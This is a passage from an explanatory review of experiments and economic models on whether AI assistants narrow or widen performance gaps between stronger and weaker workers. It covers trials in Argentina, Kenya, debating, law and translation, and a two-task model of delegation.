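Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 took part online. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but no more than half of any later course. The other 654 had completed more than half of a university or other tertiary course, and most had graduated.

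Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. The reply had to answer three questions about the cause of the problem and propose a solution, which took most people about ten minutes. A lottery gave 562 participants a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, and the other 612 worked without one. The best third of each group won gift cards worth about $18, or more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage.

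The researchers scored the replies out of 10, with two thirds of the weight on content and one third on writing. An AI model marked each reply ten times, and they averaged the results. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies by hand without knowing who had used the assistant, and the correlations between their marks and the model's were above 0.9.

The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the average for less educated people who worked alone set at zero. The follow-up is a short test that everyone took without AI after sending the reply.

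| Average score (SD) | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, working alone | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task, with the assistant | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, after working alone | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up, after using the assistant | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

The assistant raised scores by 1.242 SD among the less educated and by 0.834 SD among the more educated. The difference, −0.408 SD, is the left-hand side of the definition above and is far too large to be due to chance. The remaining gap between the two groups, 0.139 SD, could be due to chance. Less educated people with the assistant also did much better than more educated people without it.

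The share of people who found the root cause of the problem rose from 50% to 84% among the less educated and from 65% to 88% among the more educated, so the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 4.

These figures measure the effect of being offered the assistant. Among people offered it, 81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated used it, and about 13% of those who were supposed to work alone seem to have used AI anyway. The difference in use was about 70 percentage points in both education groups. Dividing each gain by that difference gives the estimated effect of using an assistant, roughly 1.8 SD for the less educated and 1.2 SD for the more educated.

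Speed was the only main result that didn't become more equal. The assistant saved more educated participants about 1.5 minutes and less educated ones about 1 minute, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

### The follow-up without the assistant

In the follow-up, participants had to state the root cause of the problem as if their boss had asked, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report. Having used the assistant didn't leave either education group worse off. Less educated people who had used it scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had worked alone. Among more educated people the difference was 0.071 SD, which could be due to chance.

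The assistant nearly closed the education gap in assisted performance but did little to narrow the gap in what people could do by themselves. When people worked without it, the gap was 0.300 SD among those who had worked alone earlier and 0.200 SD among those who had had the assistant, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Even the gain of 0.171 SD is weak evidence of learning. The follow-up came minutes after the task and concerned the same business, so people could repeat the assistant's diagnosis without being able to diagnose another problem. The gain came entirely from the question about the root cause. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had used the assistant did slightly but not significantly worse. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues say the gains "carry over" and avoid the word "learning".

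People who spent longer on the task kept more of the benefit. Cruces and colleagues grouped the participants who had the assistant by how many parts of the problem they asked it about and by whether they spent more or less time than the median. Among those who asked for a lot of help, the quick and slow participants scored similarly on the quality of their replies (1.97 SD and 1.88 SD), but in the follow-up the quick ones scored 0.07 SD and the slow ones 0.73 SD. Participants chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may just have been more conscientious, though the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for education, age and work experience.

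### Better and worse ways of using it

The researchers also analysed the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant. Both education groups sent about three messages on average, asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the problem, and usually asked the assistant to write the reply.

More educated participants gave somewhat more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem. They were also more likely to work in deliberate stages (22% versus 14%) and less likely to paste the assistant's text into the reply unchanged (60% versus 70%).

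How much of the problem users asked for help with was the best predictor of their scores, accounting for 42% of the variation. Those who asked for help with the whole problem scored about 1.5 SD higher than those who asked for help with none of it. Users whose first message gave the assistant enough context and direction scored 0.58 SD higher than those whose first message didn't. These are correlations, and more capable people may be more likely to do both.

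Cruces and colleagues suggest that the gap remains partly because more educated participants added their own work to the assistant's text. Their data offer little support for this, since people who pasted the whole text scored about as well as those who mixed it with their own writing. Better prompting may explain some of the gap, but each prompting habit would account for only 0.02 to 0.04 SD, estimated by multiplying the difference between the groups by the habit's association with scores. The habits also overlap, so these estimates can't simply be added together.

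### Why weaker users gained more

The assistant could supply structure and fluent text that weaker users lacked. The Argentine task required people to pull a diagnosis out of a report and turn it into a proposal, and the assistant could lay out those steps. Noy and Zhang's participants normally spent about half their time on a rough draft, and ChatGPT cut that share by more than half. Fluent text alone would not explain the Argentine result, because the gap narrowed about equally in writing and in content, from roughly 0.5 SD to between 0.12 and 0.14 SD. In *Will AI Democratize Skills?* (2026), Lombardi, one of the Argentine researchers, describes this as loosening limits on execution that hold back less educated people more, without making underlying abilities equal.

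In customer support, the assistant also passed on the habits of the best workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents' messages before and after they got the tool and found that weaker agents had begun to write more like strong ones. The best agents already worked in the way the tool suggested, so they had little to gain from it. Agents gained most on moderately rare problems, which they seldom saw but for which the system had enough examples to learn from.

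Customer support also offers the best evidence in these trials that people can learn from an assistant. During unexpected software outages, agents working without the suggestions still did better than before they had the tool, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. But top agents followed the suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future models may solve new problems less well if the best workers contribute fewer ideas of their own.

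In the writing experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT mostly replaced people's effort. Noy and Zhang expected that people with good ideas but poor writing might benefit most, but found no clear sign of this. About 68% of participants said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. On average, participants spent only three more minutes on the task after pasting in a large block of text, and their grades were no higher than those of ChatGPT's raw output. This is close to pure delegation, which makes people's work more equal without making their skills more equal.

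### Ceilings, choice of task and choice of people

Ceiling effects were probably small in the Argentine trial. With the assistant, 21% of the more educated scored between 9.75 and 10, compared with 13% of the less educated, so the maximum score of 10 may have held back the more educated slightly more. But when an independent researcher ranked the replies by comparing them in pairs, a method with no maximum score, the assistant still narrowed the gap significantly.

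The choice of task matters more. Lichtinger, who doubts that AI will equalize incomes, still calls the narrowing within a given task robust. But some researchers chose tasks that AI did well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the shoe tasks in advance to make sure GPT-4 could handle them, and gave the other half of the consultants a problem designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities.

In that problem, a spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand, and consultants could identify the right one only by reading some interviews carefully. Those who worked alone chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the prompting guide. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong. So an assistant can make weak and strong answers look equally good while some are still less accurate than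 others.

A British pilot suggests the same. *AI and the future of work*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a trial in which 500 people did everyday work tasks with or without an AI model released in early 2025. Scores were 25% higher on average with the model. The only task that showed no clear gain in either quality or speed was an open-ended one, writing a strategic plan.

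The Argentine task was also unusually well suited to an assistant. Everything participants needed was in one report, which the researchers had loaded into the assistant beforehand. Participants also got a short tutorial on using it. At work, people have to find documents, decide which ones matter and explain the situation to the assistant, and more educated people may be better at all three.

Recruiting participants outside firms didn't remove all selection. Participants needed a computer and at least a high school diploma, so the trial excluded the least educated people. About a third of eligible people dropped out before the end, at similar rates with and without the assistant. The trials by Noy and Zhang, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Cruces and colleagues measured performance within a single session. Only the studies of support agents and software developers observed people in their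 jobs.

### A British trial that found no narrowing by education

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, asked 1,041 British adults in July 2023 to improve a harsh, badly written email, assess two opposing essays on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to use AI. ChatGPT raised scores by 0.61 SD on the email, 0.41 SD on the essays and 0.92 SD on the text questions. Graduates and non-graduates gained about the same amount.

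Cruces and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the study, reply that education made no difference to performance without AI in this trial, so there was no education gap for ChatGPT to close. In the 2023 draft, graduates scored higher on all three tasks, though the difference was statistically clear only on the difficult text. On that task, at least, there was a gap, and it remained because both groups gained equally from ChatGPT.

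The sample may explain why the gap was small. The trial included only people who already had a ChatGPT account, about 16% of those asked in spring 2023. Non-graduates who had opened an account within months of ChatGPT's launch were probably not typical of non-graduates.

Haslberger and colleagues also measured the spread of scores within each group as a percentage of the group's average. With ChatGPT, this relative spread fell slightly on the email and the difficult text, and rose on the essays, which had no right answer. In points, the spread grew on all three tasks. On the difficult text, ChatGPT raised the average by 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so the average must have risen by more than a third. The relative spread fell only from 50% to 46%, so the spread in points grew by at least a quarter.

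ChatGPT also produced a gap between age groups. Without it, people aged 35 or under scored about the same as people over 50, or slightly better, but with it they led by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

Two differences might explain why the assistant narrowed the education gap in Argentina but not in Britain. The Argentine trial used GPT-4.1, a much better model than the July 2023 ChatGPT used in Britain. Its assistant also came with the report already loaded, whereas the British participants had to explain each task to ChatGPT themselves. If the better model made the difference, newer assistants should narrow such gaps in ordinary use too, but if the preloaded report did, the Argentine result depends on someone having set up the assistant for the user.

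## Trials in which AI assistants widened gaps, and the skills that explain it

The Argentine participants had everything they needed in one report, which the assistant could turn into a good answer. A shop owner, however, has to decide what to ask, choose among the suggestions and act on them with their own money. In several studies of open-ended work like this, stronger people gained more from AI than weaker ones, which contradicts the third premise. The best of these studies is a randomized trial in Kenya, where an AI adviser appears to have left weaker businesses worse off.

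### What makes a skill complementary

A skill is complementary to an assistant on a given task when it makes more difference to the result with the assistant than without it. In the notation of the test for substitution, this means

(S₁ − W₁) − (S₀ − W₀) > 0.

A positive number doesn't show which skill is responsible. Researchers usually sort people by how well they did before the trial, and those who did well may also have had more money, a better location or more experience. It takes further evidence to show that the assistant complements a skill rather than one of these advantages.

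Whether a gap widens or narrows can also depend on whether it is measured in points or percentages. In Kenya, however, one group seems to have gained and the other to have lost, which widens the gap on either measure.

### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 for the trial reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

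A lottery gave about half of them free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The researchers had instructed it to tailor its advice to Kenyan small firms, so if an owner asked how to raise money, it would suggest relatives or a *chama* (an informal savings group) instead of venture capital. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one.

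The other owners got business guides from the International Labour Organization. Guides like these rarely change what owners do, and only one of the 640 mentioned them afterwards. The guides served as a placebo, so that both groups received something from the researchers and had a similar reason to report good results. Both groups also got regular reminders.

Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about revenue and profit and combined the two measures into one index. Before the trial, they had split the owners at the median of the same index. The table gives the main estimates from the 2024 working paper by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. The interval is the range of effects compatible with the data.

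| Group | Effect of the adviser (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

There was no detectable effect on average. The published version reports that low performers lost nearly 10% and high performers may have gained over 15%. Changes of that size would raise the earnings of a business making $200 a month to $230 and lower those of one making $50 to $45. The gap between them would grow from $150 to $185, and the ratio from 4 to about 5.

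The AI adviser may have helped high performers, but the interval for its effect on them includes zero. Their incomes vary so much that even a large gain is hard to distinguish from chance. The evidence that the adviser hurt weaker businesses is therefore firmer than the evidence that it helped stronger ones, although both claims get equal attention.

### Similar questions, different choices

Low performers used the adviser as much as high performers did. About 88% of low performers asked it something, compared with 84% of high performers, and both groups asked about similar things, such as new business ideas, farming and finance. Each owner received about 24 suggestions on average. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict an owner's group from the owner's questions, and it did no better than chance. The same test on the adviser's answers also did no better than chance.

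In the surveys, low and high performers described different kinds of recent changes to their businesses. Among low performers, about 51% of those with the adviser mentioned discounts, lower prices or advertising, compared with 39% of those without it. High performers tended to describe changes that suited their particular business. One got advice on other sources of power during blackouts, another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and a third introduced a new car wash detergent that customers wanted.

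Cutting prices is plausible advice that can easily lose money. If a meal costs 80 shillings to make and sells for 100, cutting the price to 90 halves the profit on each meal, so the owner has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. That is unlikely if competing stalls nearby can match the cut the same day. But part of the loss could be temporary, because a discount lowers profit at once while new customers may take longer to arrive, and the surveys stopped after two months.

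In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that low performers did worse because they had asked for help with harder business tasks. In the published version, they find no such difference in the questions and attribute the result to the advice that owners chose to follow. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) say that weaker owners lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice.

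That is a big change for one dataset, and a reason to be less confident in the explanation than in the result. The researchers planned the comparison of high and low performers before the trial, but looked for the cause of the difference afterwards, by counting words in what owners had written about their businesses.

### Debaters and investors

*When GenAI Increases Inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2026) reports a trial on live debating, a task in which nobody can paste in the answer. In spring 2023, 142 undergraduates held short one-on-one debates on policy questions, such as whether the state should set rents. After a first round without ChatGPT, a lottery gave half the students ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training, while the rest prepared with the ordinary internet. Former debating champions and debating teachers scored the recordings without knowing about the experiment.

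Roldán-Monés's 2024 working paper reports that ChatGPT raised scores by 2.2% on average, a gain that could be due to chance. The gain was 11.8% for students on merit scholarships and 1.5% for the others. The 11.8% figure is based on only about 21 scholarship students, about nine of whom had ChatGPT.

A second split, which uses more people, compares students in the top and bottom halves after the first round. The top half gained from ChatGPT and the bottom half didn't. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the working paper gives it as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another. The comparison was planned, since the trial's registration, *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates*, lists the effect on inequality among the things to test.

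The judges' separate marks suggest that the difference arose in the use of evidence. ChatGPT helped students without scholarships state their position more clearly, which is mostly a matter of structure, but it made the evidence more credible only among scholarship students. The other students' marks for evidence fell slightly, though that could be chance. At the time, ChatGPT often invented references, so students who couldn't tell good evidence from bad had little to gain from more of it.

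Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among investors, in an experiment described in *The Economist*'s *How AI will divide the best from the rest* (2025). Participants used AI to analyse transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results, and then divided $1,000 in a simulated portfolio. Sophisticated investors earned returns nearly 10% higher with AI, and less sophisticated ones 2% higher. The sophisticated investors made better use of details such as research spending and share buybacks. Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew. Returns in a small simulated portfolio depend heavily on luck, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

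MIT has disowned a widely cited 2024 paper reporting that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists and did nothing for the weakest third, so the paper is not evidence either way.

### Developers and economists

The largest study outside trials, by Daniotti and colleagues, tracked more than 160,000 software developers and found that experienced ones gained most from AI. The randomized trials by Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. The observational result doesn't overturn the trials, because random assignment gives better evidence of what a tool does. But both findings could be right about their own settings. Developers in the trials worked for companies that had already hired them and set their tasks, while people in the larger study used whatever tools they liked on whatever they chose to build.

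*Equalizing or Polarizing?*, by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang, uses research records and a survey of 227 academic economists. Where economists were more exposed to AI, having research assistants made less difference to how much they produced, but seniority made more (results summarized in EconoTimes, *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap*, 2026). Junior economists used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents, so the seniors' advantage seems to come from getting more out of each use.

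Jiang and Wang's explanation is that AI does work such as cleaning data and writing code, which reduces the advantage of economists who could afford research assistants. They argue that it also makes accumulated expertise more valuable, because someone still has to pick the question and recognize a wrong result.

Two related studies, neither randomized, complicate these findings. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) compared social scientists before and after they adopted AI and found that early-career researchers gained most. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), which covers more than 56,000 economics working papers, found that papers whose authors disclose AI use thank more research assistants than the same economists' other papers do. If AI simply replaced assistants, one would expect fewer, but ambitious projects may use more of both AI and assistants.

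### Noise, old models and money

The Kenyan result could be luck, since researchers who try many ways of splitting a sample and report only the one that worked can find false patterns. Otis and colleagues had registered three splits, by business performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, and found a difference only for the first. If the adviser affected both halves of the sample equally, a gap of 0.27 SD between their effects would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. Multiplying by three to allow for the three tests gives about 4%, so the evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming.

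The estimates have also changed between versions. An early abstract for the SIE Workshop reported a gain of just over 20% for the high performers. The 2024 working paper reported just over 15%, and the published version puts the difference between the halves at more than 0.20 SD. The effects have the same signs in every version, so luck probably affects the size of the gap more than its existence. Luck is a much bigger concern in the debating study, which could reliably detect an average effect only if it was about 0.4 SD or larger.

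A better objection is that the models are old. The debaters used GPT-3.5 and the Kenyan owners used GPT-4, both far weaker than what free users get now. A better model should give fewer bad suggestions for the user to filter out. The Kenyan adviser also had no information about a business except what the owner typed. An assistant that could read the sales records might flag that a discount would lose money. Otis and colleagues suggest that better instructions or more training might reduce or reverse the harm, and Holtz says that the adviser is "just a few tweaks away" from helping most people.

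More recent evidence only partly supports the objection. GPT-4.1 narrowed the education gap in Argentina, but the task had a defined answer. Jiang and Wang's junior economists had newer tools than anyone had in 2023, used them more, and still fell further behind. Repeating the Kenyan trial with a current model would do more to resolve the question than arguing about the old model.

A lack of money to act on advice might explain part of the gap. A specific improvement such as a new product line often needs stock or equipment, and an owner who earns $15 a month can't buy much of either. In the earlier example, the farmer with too little money for seed gained less from free advice for the same reason. Otis and colleagues didn't give owners cash, so the trial can't rule this out.

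But a shortage of money would explain why poorer owners gained little, not why they lost, since an owner who can't afford a suggestion can ignore it and be no worse off. Low performers acted on the advice, and some of them spent money on advertising. A lack of reserves could still make a mistake more costly, because the business has less time to wait for a discount to pay off, but the owner would have to make a bad choice first.

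### Knowing what to ask, judging the answer and acting on it

In most of the trials that narrowed gaps, researchers made the hard decisions for participants. Imas notes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that less experienced workers tend to gain more in controlled studies where everyone is told to use AI, usually after training. When people choose for themselves, they must know what to ask, judge the answer and carry it out.

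The evidence for the first of these skills is mixed. In Argentina, people who asked for help with the whole problem scored much higher than those who asked for little, but the two education groups asked for about the same amount. In Kenya the questions were alike, though the test that compared them could have missed a subtle difference, such as one owner mentioning the competitor next door and another leaving it out.

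Of the skills that might explain the wider gaps, judging the AI's answers has the most support. In a 2024 experiment, Andrew Caplin and colleagues studied one part of this skill, calibration, which is how accurately people judge their own ability. AI helped people with low ability more than others, as in the trials that narrowed gaps. But among people of equal ability, it helped the better calibrated more, so people who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most.

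Suppose a person gets 60% of decisions right and an AI gets 80% right. If the person knows this, they follow the AI whenever the two disagree and end up at 80%. If they believe they are right 90% of the time, they overrule it and stay at 60%. An expert who is right 90% of the time but lacks confidence defers to the AI and falls to 80%. Caplin and colleagues calculated that if everyone judged their own accuracy correctly, AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much as it did in their experiment.

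This offers some hope, because knowing one's own limits is presumably easier to teach than the task itself. Knowing them helps less in the Kenyan trial, where an owner who deferred to the AI still had to choose which of its 24 ideas to try.

Carrying out advice is the hardest skill to isolate, and no study described here measured it separately from judgement or money. The debaters still had to answer an opponent aloud, however well they had prepared, and a shopkeeper who has chosen a good supplier still has to negotiate with that supplier.

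### Can people learn these skills?

Using an assistant might itself teach judgement, as the customer-support agents' good work during outages suggests. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, got a drafting assistant that Google had not yet released. After 90 days, graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the assisted lawyers' drafts 0.38 SD higher than the others', and junior lawyers had gained more than senior ones.

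Then everyone reviewed a patent without AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used the tool did 0.45 SD better. Juniors did no better on average, and their scores spread out in both directions, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

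That phrase is stronger than the data can support. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and seven of them were in the comparison group, so one or two unusual lawyers could change the result. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that only 91 of the 133 finished everything. Google also paid for the study and employs Autor's six co-authors, though a company selling AI would be unlikely to want this finding.

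*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. The estimated losses were larger among students who were the first in their family to go to university. The likely explanation for the losses is that students asked the tutor instead of doing the coursework. The estimate for all courses together was smaller, at 0.29 SD, and statistically weaker.

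Short lessons in using an assistant haven't been enough to stop gaps from widening. The debaters had 20 minutes of training and the Kenyan owners a five-minute online session, and in both trials the weaker half gained nothing or did worse. These lessons came bundled with the assistant, so their separate effect is unknown. The consultants' trial did test a prompting guide separately. On the problem designed to defeat GPT-4, consultants given the guide chose correctly less often than those given GPT-4 alone, so the guide apparently didn't teach them to doubt its answers.

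A human coach could supply the missing judgement, and Holtz told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence for adding one. The obstacle is cost, since the Kenyan adviser cost a few dollars per owner and most business training programmes cost hundreds. A cheaper arrangement might use the coach only for choosing which suggestion to try first and leave the rest to the assistant. The weekly phone lessons that raised maths scores in five countries cost about $11 per child, so a short call from a person can be affordable. A trial of the combination would need to report the low performers' profits separately, because an average gain could again hide a loss among them.

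## Why one tool can first narrow and then widen a gap

AI assistants narrowed gaps in some trials and widened them in others. The results may differ because the trials covered different kinds of work. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) suggests another possible reason, that the tools differed in how capable they were relative to the people using them. In its model, a tool can narrow a gap while it is mediocre and widen the gap in the same job once it is very good.

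### A job with two tasks

Suppose a job consists of answering customers' complaints. The worker has to diagnose what went wrong and draft a reply. Each worker has a skill at each task, and output is the square root of the two skills multiplied together:

output = √(drafting skill × diagnosis skill)

Because the two skills multiply together, being bad at one task reduces the benefit of being good at the other. For example, a well-written reply helps little if it addresses the wrong problem.

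Now the firm provides a tool that can draft. Workers hand over the drafting only if the tool does it better than they do, so output becomes

output = √(max(drafting skill, tool quality) × diagnosis skill),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The stronger worker has a drafting skill of 3 and a diagnosis skill of 6, and the weaker worker has 1 and 2. The table shows what happens as the drafting tool improves.

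| Quality of the drafting tool | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4.24 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 5.48 | 3.16 | 2.31 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 8.49 | 4.90 | 3.59 | 1.73 |

Until the tool reaches quality 3, only the weaker worker benefits from it, so the gap shrinks. Above 3, both workers use it, and their outputs differ only because of their diagnosis skills, which are 6 and 2. Each further improvement multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so their ratio stays at √(6 ÷ 2), or about 1.73, while the gap in points grows. The gap passes its original size when the tool's quality reaches about 7.5.

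At quality 12, then, the gap in points is wider than before the tool arrived, though the ratio is much lower.

The gap widens only when the two tasks depend on each other. If output were the average of the two skills, the gap would fall from 3 points to 2 and stay there however good the tool became. At the opposite extreme, the farmers' harvests depended on whichever was scarcer, know-how or seed, and free advice widened the gap between them. Benzell and Myers find that the gap also narrows and then widens in the cases in between, though the reversal is weaker when one task can partly make up for the other.

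### When the stronger worker is weak at something

In that example the stronger worker was better at both tasks, so the skills were positively correlated. Skills can also be negatively correlated, meaning that people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other.

Suppose the stronger worker has a skill of 3 in drafting and 1 in diagnosis, and the weaker worker has 1 and 2. Their outputs are 1.73 and 1.41, a gap of 0.32. A tool with a diagnosis skill of 1.5 is better at this task than the stronger worker but worse than the weaker one, so only the stronger worker uses it. That worker's output rises to 2.12 and the gap grows to 0.71. The gap keeps growing as the tool improves, because the stronger worker is also the better drafter.

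A drafting tool has the opposite effect on the same two people. At quality 1.5, it lifts the weaker worker to 1.73, and the gap disappears. At about 2.1, the gap is 0.32 again, but the worker who started behind is now ahead. A researcher who compared only the spread of output before and after would see no change, so Benzell and Myers recommend following the same people over time.

### Tools for both tasks

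The gap disappears when the tools for both tasks are good enough. In the first example, if the drafting tool has quality 12 and a diagnosis tool matches the stronger worker's skill of 6, both workers produce 8.49. If the tools are better than every worker at both tasks, everyone produces the same output, set by the quality of the tools.

The order in which the tools improve strongly affects the gap. With a drafting tool of 12 and no diagnosis tool, the gap is 3.59, but with a drafting tool of 3 and a diagnosis tool of 4, it is 0.78. Benzell and Myers conclude that the shortest path to equality is balanced progress across tasks, because a very good tool for one task makes differences in people's ability at the other tasks matter more.

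Perfect equality, however, requires every part of the job to be automatable, and Benzell and Myers describe it as an abstraction. As long as some parts can't be automated, the gap depends on the work people still have to do themselves.

### A trial of one model can't predict the next

With a drafting tool of quality 5, the gap would already be growing again from its low of 1.79, and a better tool would widen it further. Yet a trial of that tool would show both workers gaining and the weaker one gaining more, which would seem to support the equalizing argument. The Argentine trial has this pattern, and it might have measured the gap while it was still narrowing or after it had started to widen again.

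In the model, whether the strongest workers gain from the tool is a rough sign of how a better one would change the gap. If they gain nothing, the tool isn't yet better than them at any task, and improvements will probably narrow the gap for a while. If they do gain, the tool is better than them at one task or more, and the effect of improving it further depends on the tasks that remain.

The most direct evidence on improving tools comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), a trial that randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or with none. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time per task by 21.1% among translators who had been slow on a first text without AI, and by 4.9% among those who had been fast. This is the narrowing stage, in which better models help the weaker group more. However,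 Merali grouped translators by their speed on a single text, so some of the slow ones may have been careful rather than less skilled.

No comparable trial has followed a gap from narrowing to widening, so the case for a later widening rests on theory, although more than one model predicts it. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a worker who improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the worker spots something to improve with probability γ, and the process stops the first time they don't. If each improvement is worth M, the expected total value is γM ÷ (1 − γ).

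Suppose two workers each keep improving a piece of work until they fail to spot the next improvement. The stronger worker spots it 80% of the time, so makes four improvements on average, each worth 1, for a total of 4. The weaker worker spots it half the time, so makes one on average, worth 0.4. A tool that makes everyone's improvements worth 1 raises the weaker worker's total to 1 and cuts the gap from 3.6 to 3. A tool that makes them worth 2 raises the totals to 8 and 2, and the gap grows to 6. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that trials of AI may have measured the early stage, when the gap narrows, while the rise in inequality that followed computers reflects the later stage, when it widens.

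### Do the trials fit?

Benzell and Myers list ten studies of AI tools. Seven found that inequality fell, in advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. Three found that it rose, in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. *The Economist* concluded from much the same evidence that strong performers gain more on complex tasks. Benzell and Myers disagree, because in their model neither the difficulty of the work nor the general skill of the workforce determines whether inequality rises or falls. They tentatively suggest that most trials found that gaps narrowed because the tools were better than the worst workers but not the best, and because people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others.

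In customer support and in the writing experiment, the weakest people improved most and the quality of the best people's work hardly changed, as one would expect from a tool that was better than the weakest people and worse than the best. The investment study looks like the later stage, when the gap widens, presumably because the AI could summarize a transcript for anyone but investors still had to know which details mattered.

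The debating trial fits this account less clearly. Students still had to argue live themselves, which could explain why the stronger half gained more, but GPT-3.5 was probably not better than the best students at preparing a case.

The model doesn't account for people who do worse with a tool. In the model, workers hand over a task only when the tool is better at it, so having the tool never hurts them. But weaker Kenyan businesses did worse with the adviser, and so did consultants who used GPT-4 on the problem designed to make it fail.

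*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, sorts the trials differently. Gaps narrowed when the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or worked on tasks where its output was reliable. In online shopping, for example, inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. Results were unequal or harmful when users had to decide what to accept. This rule fits the Kenyan trial better, and it is compatible with the two-task model if deciding what to accept counts as one of the remaining human tasks.

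This sorting has a weakness. The researchers mostly didn't measure skill at separate tasks, so anyone applying the model to a finished trial can choose the tasks that make it fit. Benzell and Myers insist that theirs is not an "anything goes" model, and they are right when the skills and the tool's quality are known, but for most existing trials those aren't known.

### People who delegate badly

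The most serious objection is that workers may not follow the rule of handing over a task exactly when the tool is better at it. Suppose the tool has a quality of 3 at drafting but 0.5 at diagnosis, and the weaker worker from the first example uses it for both. That worker's output falls from 1.41 to 1.22. The stronger worker still does the diagnosis and stays at 4.24, so the gap grows from 2.83 to 3.02. This looks a lot like what happened in Kenya, where the owners who lost money had accepted plausible advice.

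People can also trust the tool too little. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no model. On analysis and writing tasks, graders gave people working alone an average of 3.52 out of 7 and people with a model 4.34. The best models scored above 6 on their own, but people improved poor drafts and made good ones worse, so those using the best models scored around 4.35, no better than those using the weakest.

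Participants also had a reason not to edit. A grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 fee, so some probably lost money by editing. They may not have been able to recognize the better answer, which is a harder skill than the model allows for. If this is typical, better AI will change the quality of people's work less than the model predicts, in either direction, until people learn to leave good answers alone. Speed still improved by about 8% for each year of AI progress.

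Poor delegation to AI seems to hurt less able people most. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Some got an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Less able people tended to misjudge their own accuracy more, which limited how much the AI narrowed the gap.

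*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) finds that better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and accuracy, also went with larger gains among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI raised their average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.49 points more, nearly as much as the average gain. These are associations, and both become statistically unclear in a subsample of 140 radiologists, so the effect among experts is plausible but uncertain.

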